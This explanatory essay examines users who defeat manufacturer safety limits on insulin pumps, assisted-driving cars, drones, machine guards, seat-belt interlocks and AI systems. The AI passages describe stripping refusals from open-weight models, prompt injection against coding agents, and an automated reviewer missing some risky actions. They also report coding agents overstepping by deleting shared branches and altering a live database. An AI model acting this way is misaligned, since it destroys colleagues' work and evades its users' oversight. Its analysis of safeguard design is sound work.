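# Users who remove manufacturer safety limits from autonomous systems they depend on

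## What counts as a safety limit and as removing one

Many machines and programs now act for their owners without waiting for each instruction. Their manufacturers usually build in limits, such as a maximum dose, a check that the driver is paying attention, an area the machine will not enter, or a kind of request the program will refuse. Some owners remove these limits, trick the system into ignoring them, or run the system with other software. Four otherwise dissimilar kinds of product show this practice most clearly.

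An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that adjusts the insulin a person with diabetes receives every few minutes, day and night. Manufacturers cap how fast the pump can deliver insulin and decide which software may send it commands. Thousands of people have instead used publicly available software to control their pumps, a setup known as an open-source insulin system or DIY artificial pancreas.

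Level 2 driver assistance steers a car and controls its speed while a human keeps watching. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, holds the driver fully responsible throughout. Carmakers add driver monitoring sensors that check for a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road. Some drivers have fooled those sensors, and others have switched on self-driving features their car is not approved to use.

Consumer drones use satellite navigation to hold their position and fly set routes. For years, the Chinese manufacturer DJI programmed its drones not to cross geofences, which are boundaries stored in the software around airports and other sensitive places. Some owners altered the software so that their drones would cross them.

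An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. It can carry out long tasks alone once a user connects it to other software. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. Users have altered many of them to stop refusing, and call these uncensored models.

### Limits that protect people, and limits that protect something else

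A safety limit is a restriction that the manufacturer builds into a product to prevent harm. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a similar concept, the "safety function", as a function that serves a measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A restriction that its maker describes as protective therefore does not meet this definition if its absence would endanger nobody.

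Many restrictions fail both tests. Volkswagen's ID.3 electric car can produce about 168 horsepower, but its software limits it to about 148 unless the owner pays. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Car buyers have to pay extra to unlock horsepower on Volkswagen vehicles* that the upgrade costs £16.50 a month or £649 permanently. Since Volkswagen lifts the limit for any owner who pays, it probably did not install it to prevent injuries.

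Other limits keep a product inside a legal category or help the maker defend itself in court. These are harder to separate from safety limits because the same mechanism often serves both purposes. According to the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a driving system counts as Level 2 because the manufacturer states that a human supervisor is responsible for safety, and an advanced one might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. The car's attention check protects people by keeping that supervisor watching. It also supports the company's position, after a crash, that watching was the driver's job. An outsider can rarely tell whether safety or legal concerns determined the design.

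In a better documented case, the same lock on farm machinery protected other people from exhaust, kept the manufacturer within the law, and kept repair customers at its dealerships. Modern diesel tractors have emission controls, and US law forbids tampering with them. Manufacturers read that law as a reason to keep repair tools and software from farmers and independent workshops, which sent the repair business to their authorised dealers. In EPA (2026), the announcement of new guidance from the US environmental regulator, the agency's head accused manufacturers of wrongly using clean-air law "to monopolize the repair markets". Their motives may have been more mixed, since John Deere, the tractor company, had itself asked the agency in June 2025 to confirm that temporary overrides for repair are lawful.

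A lock that a manufacturer adds partly for safety and partly for other reasons still counts as a safety limit if removing it raises the risk of harm. The other reasons affect how much deference the lock deserves, but that is a separate question.

### Four ways of removing a limit

Factory engineers have long used the word "defeat" for what users do to such limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the final draft of an international standard on interlocks, devices that keep a dangerous machine from running while its guard is open. It defines defeat as disabling or bypassing an interlock, with the result that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. The definition covers only foreseeable acts, done by hand or with objects within easy reach, such as keys, coins, adhesive tape and string.

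Removing a limit extends the same idea to software. It means any change a user makes that stops a safety limit from working as the manufacturer intended. Users do this in four ways.

The plainest way to remove a limit is to delete it, so that it no longer exists in the copy the user runs. Uncensored models are an example. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines the practice as an alteration that targets the refusals training put into the model's parameters. Switching off a separate filter that screens the model's answers from outside is a different and much shallower change.

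Feeding a monitor's sensor a false signal leaves the safety limit in place. The software is unchanged, so inspecting it would find nothing wrong.

A user who replaces the controller keeps the hardware but has different software make the decisions, under its own limits. In open-source insulin systems, for example, the pump and sensor are ordinary approved devices, but the user chooses and installs the program that decides how much insulin to give.

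Unlocking means switching on a function that the manufacturer installed but disabled for that product, buyer or country. It removes a safety limit only if safety was a reason for disabling the function. An ID.3 owner who unlocked the paid horsepower upgrade without paying would be avoiding a charge, not removing a safety limit.

Misusing an unaltered product is different from removing a safety limit. An example is reading a phone while the driver assistance is on and the attention check is working normally. European machinery law requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use in their risk analysis, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards. The distinction is less clear for AI models. A person who gets past a model's refusal with an invented story has altered nothing, yet the story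 works rather like a false signal to a sensor. The practical difference is that the trick ends with the conversation, whereas an uncensored model stays uncensored for everyone who gets a copy.

Repair also differs from removing a safety limit. The US FDA's *Remanufacturing and Servicing Medical Devices* separates servicing, which returns a device to the original maker's safety and performance specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes those specifications or the intended use. The agency classifies work by what people do to the device, regardless of what they call themselves. Replacing a battery contact in an insulin pump is servicing, but giving the pump a new controller that decides doses is hard to describe that way. Repair can involve temporarily suspending a limit, as the EPA allows for emission controls, so whether someone has removed a limit has to be judged by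 the state in which they leave the machine.

Finally, in a sanctioned override, the manufacturer provides a way around its own limit. When DJI expanded its geofence in 2015, it let owners with verified accounts authorise their own flights in some of the blocked zones (Fortune, 2015). The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. It counts a physical or digital change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to require further protective measures.

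### What the user loses when the system stops

Dependence is what the user loses if the system stops or refuses. It varies greatly across the four kinds of product and explains much of why people who would never tamper with a car will alter a medical device.

A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin every hour and is in danger within hours if the supply stops. Their dependence on the software that automates delivery is narrower. It provides constant correction, which matters most at night, when the alternative is waking to an alarm for a finger-prick or, for a child, having a parent check on them. When glucose readings are missing or contradictory, the software described by OpenAPS, the project behind an early open-source insulin system, falls back to the background dosing already programmed into the pump. If the whole system fails, the person has to dose by hand. Healio (2022) reported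 advice that clinicians who start someone on automated delivery should explain how to dose insulin if the system fails and consider the possibility that supplies run out.

A driver who wants a rest is in a different position, because if the driver assistance switches off, the driver can simply drive. Officially the loss is even smaller. A driver who defeats the attention check in order to rest wants something the manufacturer never sold. According to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page from the US accident investigators, drivers using partial automation must supervise constantly, stay alert and be ready to take over at any time.

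How much someone depends on a device is determined more by who they are and their situation than by the device itself. A geofence that inconveniences a hobbyist can delay a rescue team using the same drone. When an AI model refuses a request, the user usually loses some time, since other models and ordinary search are available, but a security analyst responding to an attack might lose more.

Heavy dependence also strengthens the case for altering a system that serves its user badly, but it makes mistakes in the alteration more harmful, because a sleeping user is not checking what the pump does.

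### Who bears the risk, and who can undo it

An insulin overdose injures the person wearing the pump. This is risk to self, which adults ordinarily have wide freedom to take. Third-party risk falls on people who did not choose the modification, such as passengers, pedestrians and other drivers when someone fools a car's attention check, or people beneath a drone or aboard a nearby aircraft. Insulin systems can also pose third-party risk when parents install one for a small child, who did not choose it, although parents routinely make medical choices for their children.

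An uncensored model can harm people anywhere, whereas cars and drones endanger people nearby. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* announces a study in which researchers were able to bypass the protections of all 21 models they tested. It lists mass disinformation as one concern, and the victims might never learn which model produced it.

The Machinery Regulation requires the European Commission to consider several criteria when it decides whether a category of machine needs stricter assessment. These are how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid or limit the harm. The criteria also suit altered products well. For example, a person who wears an insulin pump can at least watch a glucose reading and eat something, while a pedestrian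 cannot know that the driver of an approaching car has stopped paying attention.

A modification can be reversible even when the harm it causes is not. A driver can take a weight off a steering wheel in a second, but that does nothing for anyone already hit. Most changes to pumps, cars and drones are reversible in this limited sense, because the owner can restore the original arrangement and usually only one machine is involved. An altered AI model can't be recalled once other people have copies on their own computers. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, an analysis of terrorist misuse, that a developer that hosts its own model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. Nobody has that control over downloaded copies. 10a Labs found that other people repackage uncensored models and post them under separate accounts and on separate sites, so copies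 remain available after the original is removed, and even the person who altered the model may be unable to withdraw it.

### Where the definitions come under strain

An open-source insulin program with dose caps of its own looks at first like a poor example of removing anything. The pump's maximum rate stays in force, and the program may set a lower one. The original OpenAPS program could not order one-off doses at all. Its designers reasoned that pumps limit the size of such a dose but generally not how often it can recur, so a fault that repeated the command could kill. They confined the program to adjusting the background rate, and only to levels that the user could offset by eating sugar. (A later version does give small one-off doses, after further checks.)

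The users removed the manufacturer's control over which software may command the pump. That control plausibly prevents harm by keeping untested programs and intruders away from a device that can deliver a lethal dose, and it plausibly protects the manufacturer's business too. Under the definition, the users have removed a safety limit, even if they end up with more safeguards than they started with. Calling this removal leaves open whether they are worse off. But the caps now come from a community of users, and the person they protect can change them.

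Hanging a weight on a steering wheel is the clearest case of deceiving a monitor, even though the software is untouched and a driver might call it careless use of a normal car. The weight's only purpose is to make the carmaker's sensor register a hand, and the method descends directly from the use of coins and adhesive tape on the factory floor. It is also more serious than it looks. The main safeguard in a Level 2 car is the driver's attention, and the attention check exists to maintain it, so a driver who hangs the weight may disable both.

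Drone owners with official permission to fly are easier to sympathise with. In the United States, a pilot could get instant approval to fly in controlled airspace near an airport from an automated system run under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot still had to apply to DJI for what the company called an unlocking licence and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI has since acknowledged that its geofencing map followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's data, and that the delays burdened public safety agencies in particular. The FAA does not require drone makers to include geofencing, as it confirmed in a statement for Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*.

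An owner who waited for the licence used a sanctioned override, whatever DJI called it, but one who stripped out the geofence removed a safety limit, even if the flight that followed was lawful and safe. Legal permission and the manufacturer's permission are separate, and either can be missing. The removal also outlasts the flight it was made for. Official approval covers a particular place and time, while a drone without a geofence can enter any zone on any day. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocked zones on most of its US drones with warnings and described the system as having always been educational, although it had kept drones from taking off.

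Lifting an e-bike's speed cap meets nearly every test for removing a safety limit. In the European Union, the motor must cut out at 25 km/h for the machine to count legally as a bicycle rather than a motor vehicle. ZIV (2025), a position paper from the German bicycle industry, and CONEBI's *Position Paper on Tampering of EPACs* (2025), from its European counterpart, both warn that the brakes, frames and forks on these bikes are not made for sustained higher speeds. Both groups also have a commercial stake, since their customers can ride without a licence or compulsory insurance only as long as the law treats e-bikes as bicycles, and CONEBI openly wants to preserve that status. The cap therefore serves regulatory and commercial purposes as well as safety, and lifting it puts other people on the cycle path at risk.

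Another reason to exclude the e-bike is that it does not act for its rider. The motor helps only while the rider pedals, and the rider does all the steering, braking and looking ahead. Removing the speed cap makes the bike faster but does not transfer any decisions from the rider to the machine. By contrast, the limits on the pump, the car, the drone and the AI model govern what happens while the user may be asleep, distracted or elsewhere.

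## Inconvenience as a reason for defeating safeguards

People with diabetes who replaced the controller on their insulin pumps had a medical need that commercial products did not meet. Many people who remove a safety limit have less serious reasons, such as finishing a job sooner or silencing a buzzer. Safety engineers use the term "incentive to defeat" for the time, comfort or capability a user gains by bypassing a safeguard. This incentive depends on the safeguard as much as on the person, because users gain little by defeating one that doesn't inconvenience them.

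A guard that slows a job does so every time, while the accident it prevents may never happen to that worker. In extreme cases, the safeguard stops the job altogether, as it did with at least two factory machines that Tomei (2012) describes in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*. A worker who bypasses such a guard is hardly careless, since the machine would otherwise stand idle.

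### Bypassed guards in German factories

In the early 2000s, German accident investigators suspected that metalworkers were deliberately disabling machine guards, but the accident statistics had no category for it. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) set out to measure the practice for HVBG, then the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, using two questionnaires. In the first, 940 people estimated how common bypassing was and gave reasons for it. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were managers and staff on training courses. In the second, inspectors on routine factory visits described 202 machines with a disabled guard that they had found themselves or that staff had pointed out. Where possible, the inspectors asked the operator what the bypass was for.

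The 940 respondents estimated that workers had bypassed almost 37% of protective devices, either permanently or from time to time, according to the full report, published by HVBG's successor, DGUV. Company safety specialists put the share at just under a third. Both figures are opinions rather than counts. A later survey of about 840 safety specialists produced estimates that more than a quarter of all machines had been tampered with and that roughly 10,000 injuries a year resulted, as reported in *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. DGUV recruited those respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people already worried about tampering may have been more likely to answer. Because the first survey asked about guards and the second about machines, the lower figure doesn't show that tampering declined.

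Time was the main reason for defeating safeguards, accounting for 43% of the answers in the general questionnaire: 22% mentioned faster work, 14% pressure to perform and 7% higher output. Operators gave similar reasons for their own machines. About a quarter said the bypass sped up the work, others said the guard blocked their view of it, and just over 9% said the process could not run without the bypass.

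Designers are partly to blame for workers bypassing guards. Where workers had bypassed a guard for automatic running or setup, about 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that work with the guard active. Since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, old equipment does not explain the problem.

Other findings are harder to blame on the designer. When workers bypassed a guard for a special task, they left the bypass in place for normal automatic running in more than two thirds of cases, although they could nearly always have undone it quickly. Operators rated the resulting danger 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it 4.2. The researchers suggest that people who have done something a thousand times without an accident come to believe there will never be one. Employers tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases, and in about 14% they expected operators to work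 that way.

The survey can't show how much each cause contributed, because the inspectors described only machines with a disabled guard. A better test would compare identical machines in different factories. If workers bypass the same guard nearly everywhere, the design is probably at fault, but if they do it only in some factories, the management or the workforce is the more likely cause.

### Reducing the motive before the opportunity

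ISO 14119, the interlock standard that defines defeat, has long required designers to make interlocks hard to defeat. The current edition, which ISO published in 2024, also requires designers to consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock.

NHP Electrical's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014), a supplier's guide, advises designers to look first for motives to defeat a safeguard. The job might go much faster without the interlock, or the guard might block the operator's view or hearing, or mean a lot of extra walking. The designer then tries to remove the motive, for example by fitting a transparent guard where the operator needs to see the work. The designer turns to devices that are harder to defeat only if a motive remains. These include switches that respond only to a matching coded part.

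The emphasis on motive has grown. The 2013 edition added an annex for evaluating the motive to defeat interlocks, according to a guide by the sensor manufacturer SICK. The relevant clause in that edition was still titled "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices" (ISO, 2013). The newer edition's contents list, as given by the German standards body DIN, includes the heading "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat".

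The German survey suggests why the order matters. Bypasses took about 12 minutes on average, and three quarters of them required no bought or specially made tool. A better lock might lengthen that to an hour, but the operator would spend the hour once and save time on every workpiece afterwards.

### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s only 12 to 15% of Americans wore seat belts, and no law required them to. NHTSA wanted cars to protect occupants automatically, for example with air bags, but the technology was not ready. As a stopgap, the agency required nearly all new cars from 15 August 1973 to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had fastened a belt.

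A trial using rental cars had given some warning of what would happen. *Buckling Up* (2004), the Transportation Research Board's review of belt technology, found no other trial that NHTSA had funded beforehand. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock, about 50% in cars with only a light and buzzer, and 23% in cars with neither. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own.

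*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a report for NHTSA, drew on observations of traffic in 19 cities and telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. One driver in three said that someone had disabled the interlock. Another 13% left it working but fooled it some or most of the time, an early example of deceiving a monitor.

Even so, belt use rose sharply. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front passengers in 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 3 to 6% in 1973 cars during that year. Part of the gain may have come from the new one-piece belt, which arrived with the interlock. But by November, the figure for 1974 cars had fallen to 41%. Owners were gradually learning to get round the system. Of those who had owned the car for six months or less, 30% reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to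 18 months.

Nearly one driver in five reported a malfunction in the interlock, and 9% had a car that would not start even after they had fastened the belt. Some 46% found the shoulder belt uncomfortable. Westefeld and Phillips also found that 72% of drivers with no complaints about comfort usually wore both belts, against 7% of those with the most complaints. Some of that correlation was built into their scale, which counted having bypassed the interlock because of discomfort as a complaint. Other drivers had reasons that better belt design could not have addressed, such as a belief that short trips were safe or an objection on principle.

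Later research gives better evidence because it asked the same people about different designs. In a 2017 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, about 80% of participants would accept an interlock that acted on the gearshift, while only 32% favoured one that acted on the ignition, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. General Motors data cited by the National Academies help to explain the gap, showing that about 70% of motorists fasten their belts only some time after starting the car. The 1974 interlock therefore obstructed many people who would have worn a belt anyway, which gave them a reason to disconnect it. Participants in the 2017 study were only predicting their own behaviour, so the real test would be to sell both designs and count how many owners disable each.

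Owners who disliked the interlock also complained to their representatives. On 27 October 1974, little more than a year after the requirement took effect, Congress barred safety standards from requiring the interlock or accepting it as a way to comply. The same provision, preserved in the U.S. Code (2009), limited belt buzzers to eight seconds. NHTSA switched to a chime and light lasting four to eight seconds. In a 1976 trial with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with that reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

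A third of owners had disabled their interlocks, but the political reaction ended the requirement for everyone, including the 54% who had neither disabled nor worked around theirs. The eight-second limit no longer applies, but the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still prohibits standards from requiring a belt interlock. Drivers have meanwhile become more tolerant. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), most vehicles now have a front belt warning that lasts at least 90 seconds, which manufacturers added voluntarily, and front belt use was 91.6% in 2022.

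### Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI model that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user's permission for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These prompts are a safety limit because a wrong command can destroy work or expose passwords. Like the attention check in a car, they require a supervisor to keep making small responses, nearly all of which turn out not to matter.

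Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched off every prompt or told the program not to ask again about a type of command.

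New users let about 20% of sessions run without any manual approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The share rises as they gain experience. Anthropic took the increase as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledged that some users may simply have been setting the product up the way they liked it (text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

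The approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If nearly all commands are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will still approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. However, people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, which is rarely a reason to reject a single command.

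Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the low overall figure may exaggerate how inattentive real users are. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout. The drop suggests that repeated prompts wear down attention, which is a fault in the safeguard's design.

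Real losses are harder to interpret. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an engineer asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a piece of software. The engineer may have meant only the copies on one computer, but the agent deleted branches on the shared server, where colleagues may have been relying on them. In another incident, an agent attempted to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager models that go beyond what the user intended, but it does not say whether anyone had approved the commands, which is the most important missing detail. The loss followed from a choice if the engineer had switched the prompts off, but if the engineer approved the deletion after dozens of routine prompts, the prompts had failed in the way one would expect from the experiment. A useful incident report would therefore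 record which prompts were active, how many the user had already answered and how long the user looked at the last one.

### Automatic checks in place of prompts

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second AI model to review risky actions before they run. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. A quick first pass stops anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

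In March 2026 auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic considered auto mode a clear improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who read each prompt carefully. By August, after auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic was more confident and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

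Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also gains commercially when agents run longer without interruption. A study that randomly assigned users to a mode for their own projects would be more convincing.

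OpenAI offers a similar check, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. They succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in just under 6% with Auto-review on. Against the latest Claude models, they succeeded in 0.09% of attempts with no extra safeguards and in none with auto mode, so Claude's resistance came almost entirely from the model itself. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

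Like the machinery standard, auto mode first reduces the motive for defeating safeguards, by interrupting the user less, and then the opportunity, by ignoring any standing permission broad enough to let almost every command through. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were moving towards switching off the checks entirely. If the share of sessions with all checks off falls now that auto mode is the default, that will be good evidence that the old prompts were the problem. If it hardly changes, some users probably don't want any supervision, however convenient it is.

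### When the maker supplies the off switch

Anthropic provides the setting that turns off every prompt, so the override is sanctioned. The setting's name includes a warning, and Anthropic says using it is unsafe in most situations.

Anthropic's setting is a borderline case because, as with deleting the limit, no person checks a command before it runs. It is also much broader than the override DJI once offered drone owners, who had to apply to fly in a particular zone. The setting covers every command in a session, and nobody at Anthropic reviews the decision to turn it on, though an employer may forbid it.

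The German researchers faced a similar problem. In 10 of their 202 cases, the manufacturer had supplied the means of bypassing the guard with the machine, and in 19 its service staff had shown the customer what was possible. The researchers still counted these as bypasses because their definition, like ISO's, depended on how someone used the machine, regardless of who had provided the means.

By that test, the answer for coding agents depends on where the agent is working. A user who switches off the prompts gives up very little protection if the agent runs in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in reach, but removes a safeguard that other people depend on if the agent can reach a company's live database. Some users make this distinction themselves. Kai, an engineer Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves each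 step by hand when the work affects other teams.

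## Why people with diabetes built their own insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes who replaced the controller on their insulin pumps had more at stake than engineers who switch off approval prompts, which mostly saves time. The stakes for people with diabetes included whether they could safely sleep through the night.

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. People with the condition therefore have to take insulin. Too much makes blood glucose fall (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion and unconsciousness, and can kill within hours. Too little lets glucose rise. A severe shortage leads over hours or days to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also be fatal. A mild shortage that lasts for years damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart.

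The right insulin dose keeps changing with food, exercise, illness and hormones. Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019, reprinted from The Atlantic) describes a woman who used to plan hours ahead for a walk, a meal or even a hot shower, which can affect how the body absorbs insulin. A glucose sensor and a pump help but still leave the wearer with dozens of potentially life-and-death decisions a day, according to O'Donnell and Quigley (2026) in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*.

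### How automated delivery works

The sensor sits just under the skin and reports the glucose level in the fluid around the cells every five minutes. The pump delivers a slow background supply of insulin, plus larger doses that the wearer orders at meals. Without software to connect the two, the wearer has to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves.

Automated insulin delivery takes over much of that work. In OpenAPS's published design, the program starts each cycle by collecting the latest glucose reading and the pump's record of recently delivered insulin. It then estimates how much insulin is still active in the body, because even fast insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect. A program that reacted only to the current reading would keep adding insulin to treat high glucose that earlier doses were about to bring down.

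Next, the program forecasts glucose by taking the current level and subtracting the fall that the active insulin should cause, based on how strongly that person usually responds to insulin. It also compares recent readings with the change that insulin alone should have produced. If glucose is rising faster than that, perhaps because the person has eaten, the program extends the trend for a while, which raises the forecast.

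If the forecast is above the target range, the program briefly increases the pump's background insulin rate. If the forecast is below the range, the program slows or stops the supply. If the signals conflict, it restores the normal rate. The program checks that the pump has accepted each command, then repeats the process five minutes later with a new reading.

This repetition corrects many errors. If someone rolls onto their sensor while asleep, they can cause a false low reading that makes the program withhold insulin, but it can resume delivery within minutes. Each change to the background rate also expires by itself, so if the controller's battery dies, the pump returns to its ordinary programmed rate.

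Meals are harder to manage because food can raise glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. Users of most systems therefore enter the carbohydrates in each meal, which is why engineers call these systems "hybrid" closed loops.

### Limits in commercial and open-source systems

In 2016, the FDA approved the first commercial system of this kind in the United States, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. It worked only with Medtronic's own pump, sensor and software. People who stayed with open-source systems told Nextgov that those systems gave them more freedom to set a glucose target. In *Why #WeAreNotWaiting*, a survey by Braune, Gajewska and colleagues (2021), one user complained that commercial systems "hard wire an unambitious target more concerned with legal liability".

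That user had a point, although a fixed target is also a safety limit. A higher target keeps the wearer further from a dangerous low tonight, but it leaves more glucose in the blood over decades. The manufacturer chooses one target for everybody, and it probably also has a legal reason to set it high, since a family can more easily blame a pump for a sudden death than for eye damage 30 years later.

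Commercial systems have other limits. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems switch to a limited or manual mode, or require a calibration, when glucose stays high. Manufacturers have relaxed some of these restrictions. MiniMed, a manufacturer, compares four current systems in *Not all insulin pumps are created equal*. Two offer a flexible target that goes as low as MiniMed's chosen threshold, and three cap the size of automatic correction doses.

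The open-source systems have their own limits. Besides capping the background rate, OpenAPS as first installed can hold back insulin when glucose is falling but won't add extra for a high reading until the user allows it. The later version, which gives small one-off doses, first checks the pump's records and the insulin left in its reservoir to confirm that it has counted every earlier dose. It then gives only part of the amount it calculates, so that if two controllers run at once by mistake, their combined dose still won't exceed the full amount. *Wichtigste AAPS-Funktionalitäten*, the German documentation for the related program AndroidAPS, describes fixed upper limits that differ for children, teenagers and adults.

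Users of open-source automated insulin delivery (AID) systems can change far more settings than users of commercial devices can. *Translating Data Into Decisions for Open Source AID Systems*, guidance from the US diabetes educators' association ADCES, warns that users may choose unsuitable settings, deliberately or by accident. Open-source systems generally limit the damage a bad setting can do, rather than blocking many bad settings as commercial systems do.

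The caps also depend on volunteers testing the software properly. Some users of iAPS, a popular open-source program, came to believe that its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing or review. About 50 volunteers started a separate version called Trio. O'Donnell, who belongs to the movement, and Quigley see this as evidence that the community can regulate itself. It also means people may have been relying on software that other experienced users considered under-tested.

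### From watching glucose to controlling insulin

The movement began with parents who wanted to see their son's glucose readings while he was at school. In February 2013, the four-year-old, who had just developed type 1 diabetes, started wearing a glucose sensor. His father, a programmer, wrote code that sent the readings to the internet through a smartphone (Lee, Hirschfeld and Wedding, *A Patient-Designed Do-It-Yourself Mobile Technology System for Diabetes*, 2016). He announced this on Twitter, and other parents and patients with programming skills asked for the code.

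The group released its work as Nightscout. The father, John Costik, told ASweetLife's *CGM in the Cloud* that making the project open source was the only way to reach more people "without waiting years". Within 18 months, its Facebook group grew from about 40 members to more than 15,000 in the United States alone. Nightscout displayed readings but did not control a pump. Its main danger was that a parent would rely on it and miss an episode of low blood sugar when a cable broke or the data stopped arriving.

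Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand used Nightscout's method of getting data off the sensor in a program that gave dosing advice, and later connected the program to a pump. The OpenAPS project history dates their system to autumn 2013, while Nextgov places the discovery that outsiders could control certain pumps in 2014. Lewis and Leibrand published their code in 2015 and gave up any proprietary rights to it. Other volunteers then produced AndroidAPS for Android phones and Loop for iPhones.

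The movement's slogan, #WeAreNotWaiting, expressed frustration with slow product development and delayed approvals, according to the review *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*. O'Donnell and Quigley estimate that a commercial system can take more than eight years and tens of millions of dollars to reach the market. Regulators did not always cause the delay. Healio's *As DIY ‘loopers’ reinvent artificial pancreas, endocrinologists confront safety, liability concerns* reports that the FDA approved Medtronic's 670G in 103 days, after two years of monthly meetings with the company. The approval came three years earlier than Medtronic had expected.

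### The market in old pumps

The software was free, but it needed a pump that would accept its commands. Some discontinued Medtronic models did because of a security flaw, which made them more desirable than their replacements. Doug Boss, a 55-year-old IT worker in Texas, had a new pump under warranty at home when he met a stranger from Craigslist in a police station car park to buy old ones.

Buyers could spend months looking for an old pump. The usual price was about $500, compared with more than $7,000 for a new Medtronic pump, and other users mocked sellers who asked for $1,000 to $3,000. To get software they preferred, users accepted pumps that were out of warranty and not waterproof. One woman covered hers in packing tape, and Boss kept spares in case one broke.

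The manufacturer had left the pump open to outside commands, so people building their own systems had little need to bypass its security, but strangers could send commands too. On 27 June 2019 the FDA announced that Medtronic was recalling certain MiniMed insulin pumps. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explained that someone nearby could connect wirelessly and make the pump deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so it offered replacements. ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), a notice from the American College of Physicians, reported that about 4,000 US patients may have been affected. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

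Boss had already weighed the risk of an attack. An attacker would need his pump's serial number and have to get physically close, whereas he could easily forget to tell the software about a cup of coffee. His judgement was reasonable for an informed user who gained better blood sugar control every night. People who wore the same pump without any outside software carried the risk and got nothing in return, so the recall was clearly in their interest. But a homemade-system user who exchanged an old pump for a secure one could lose the whole system.

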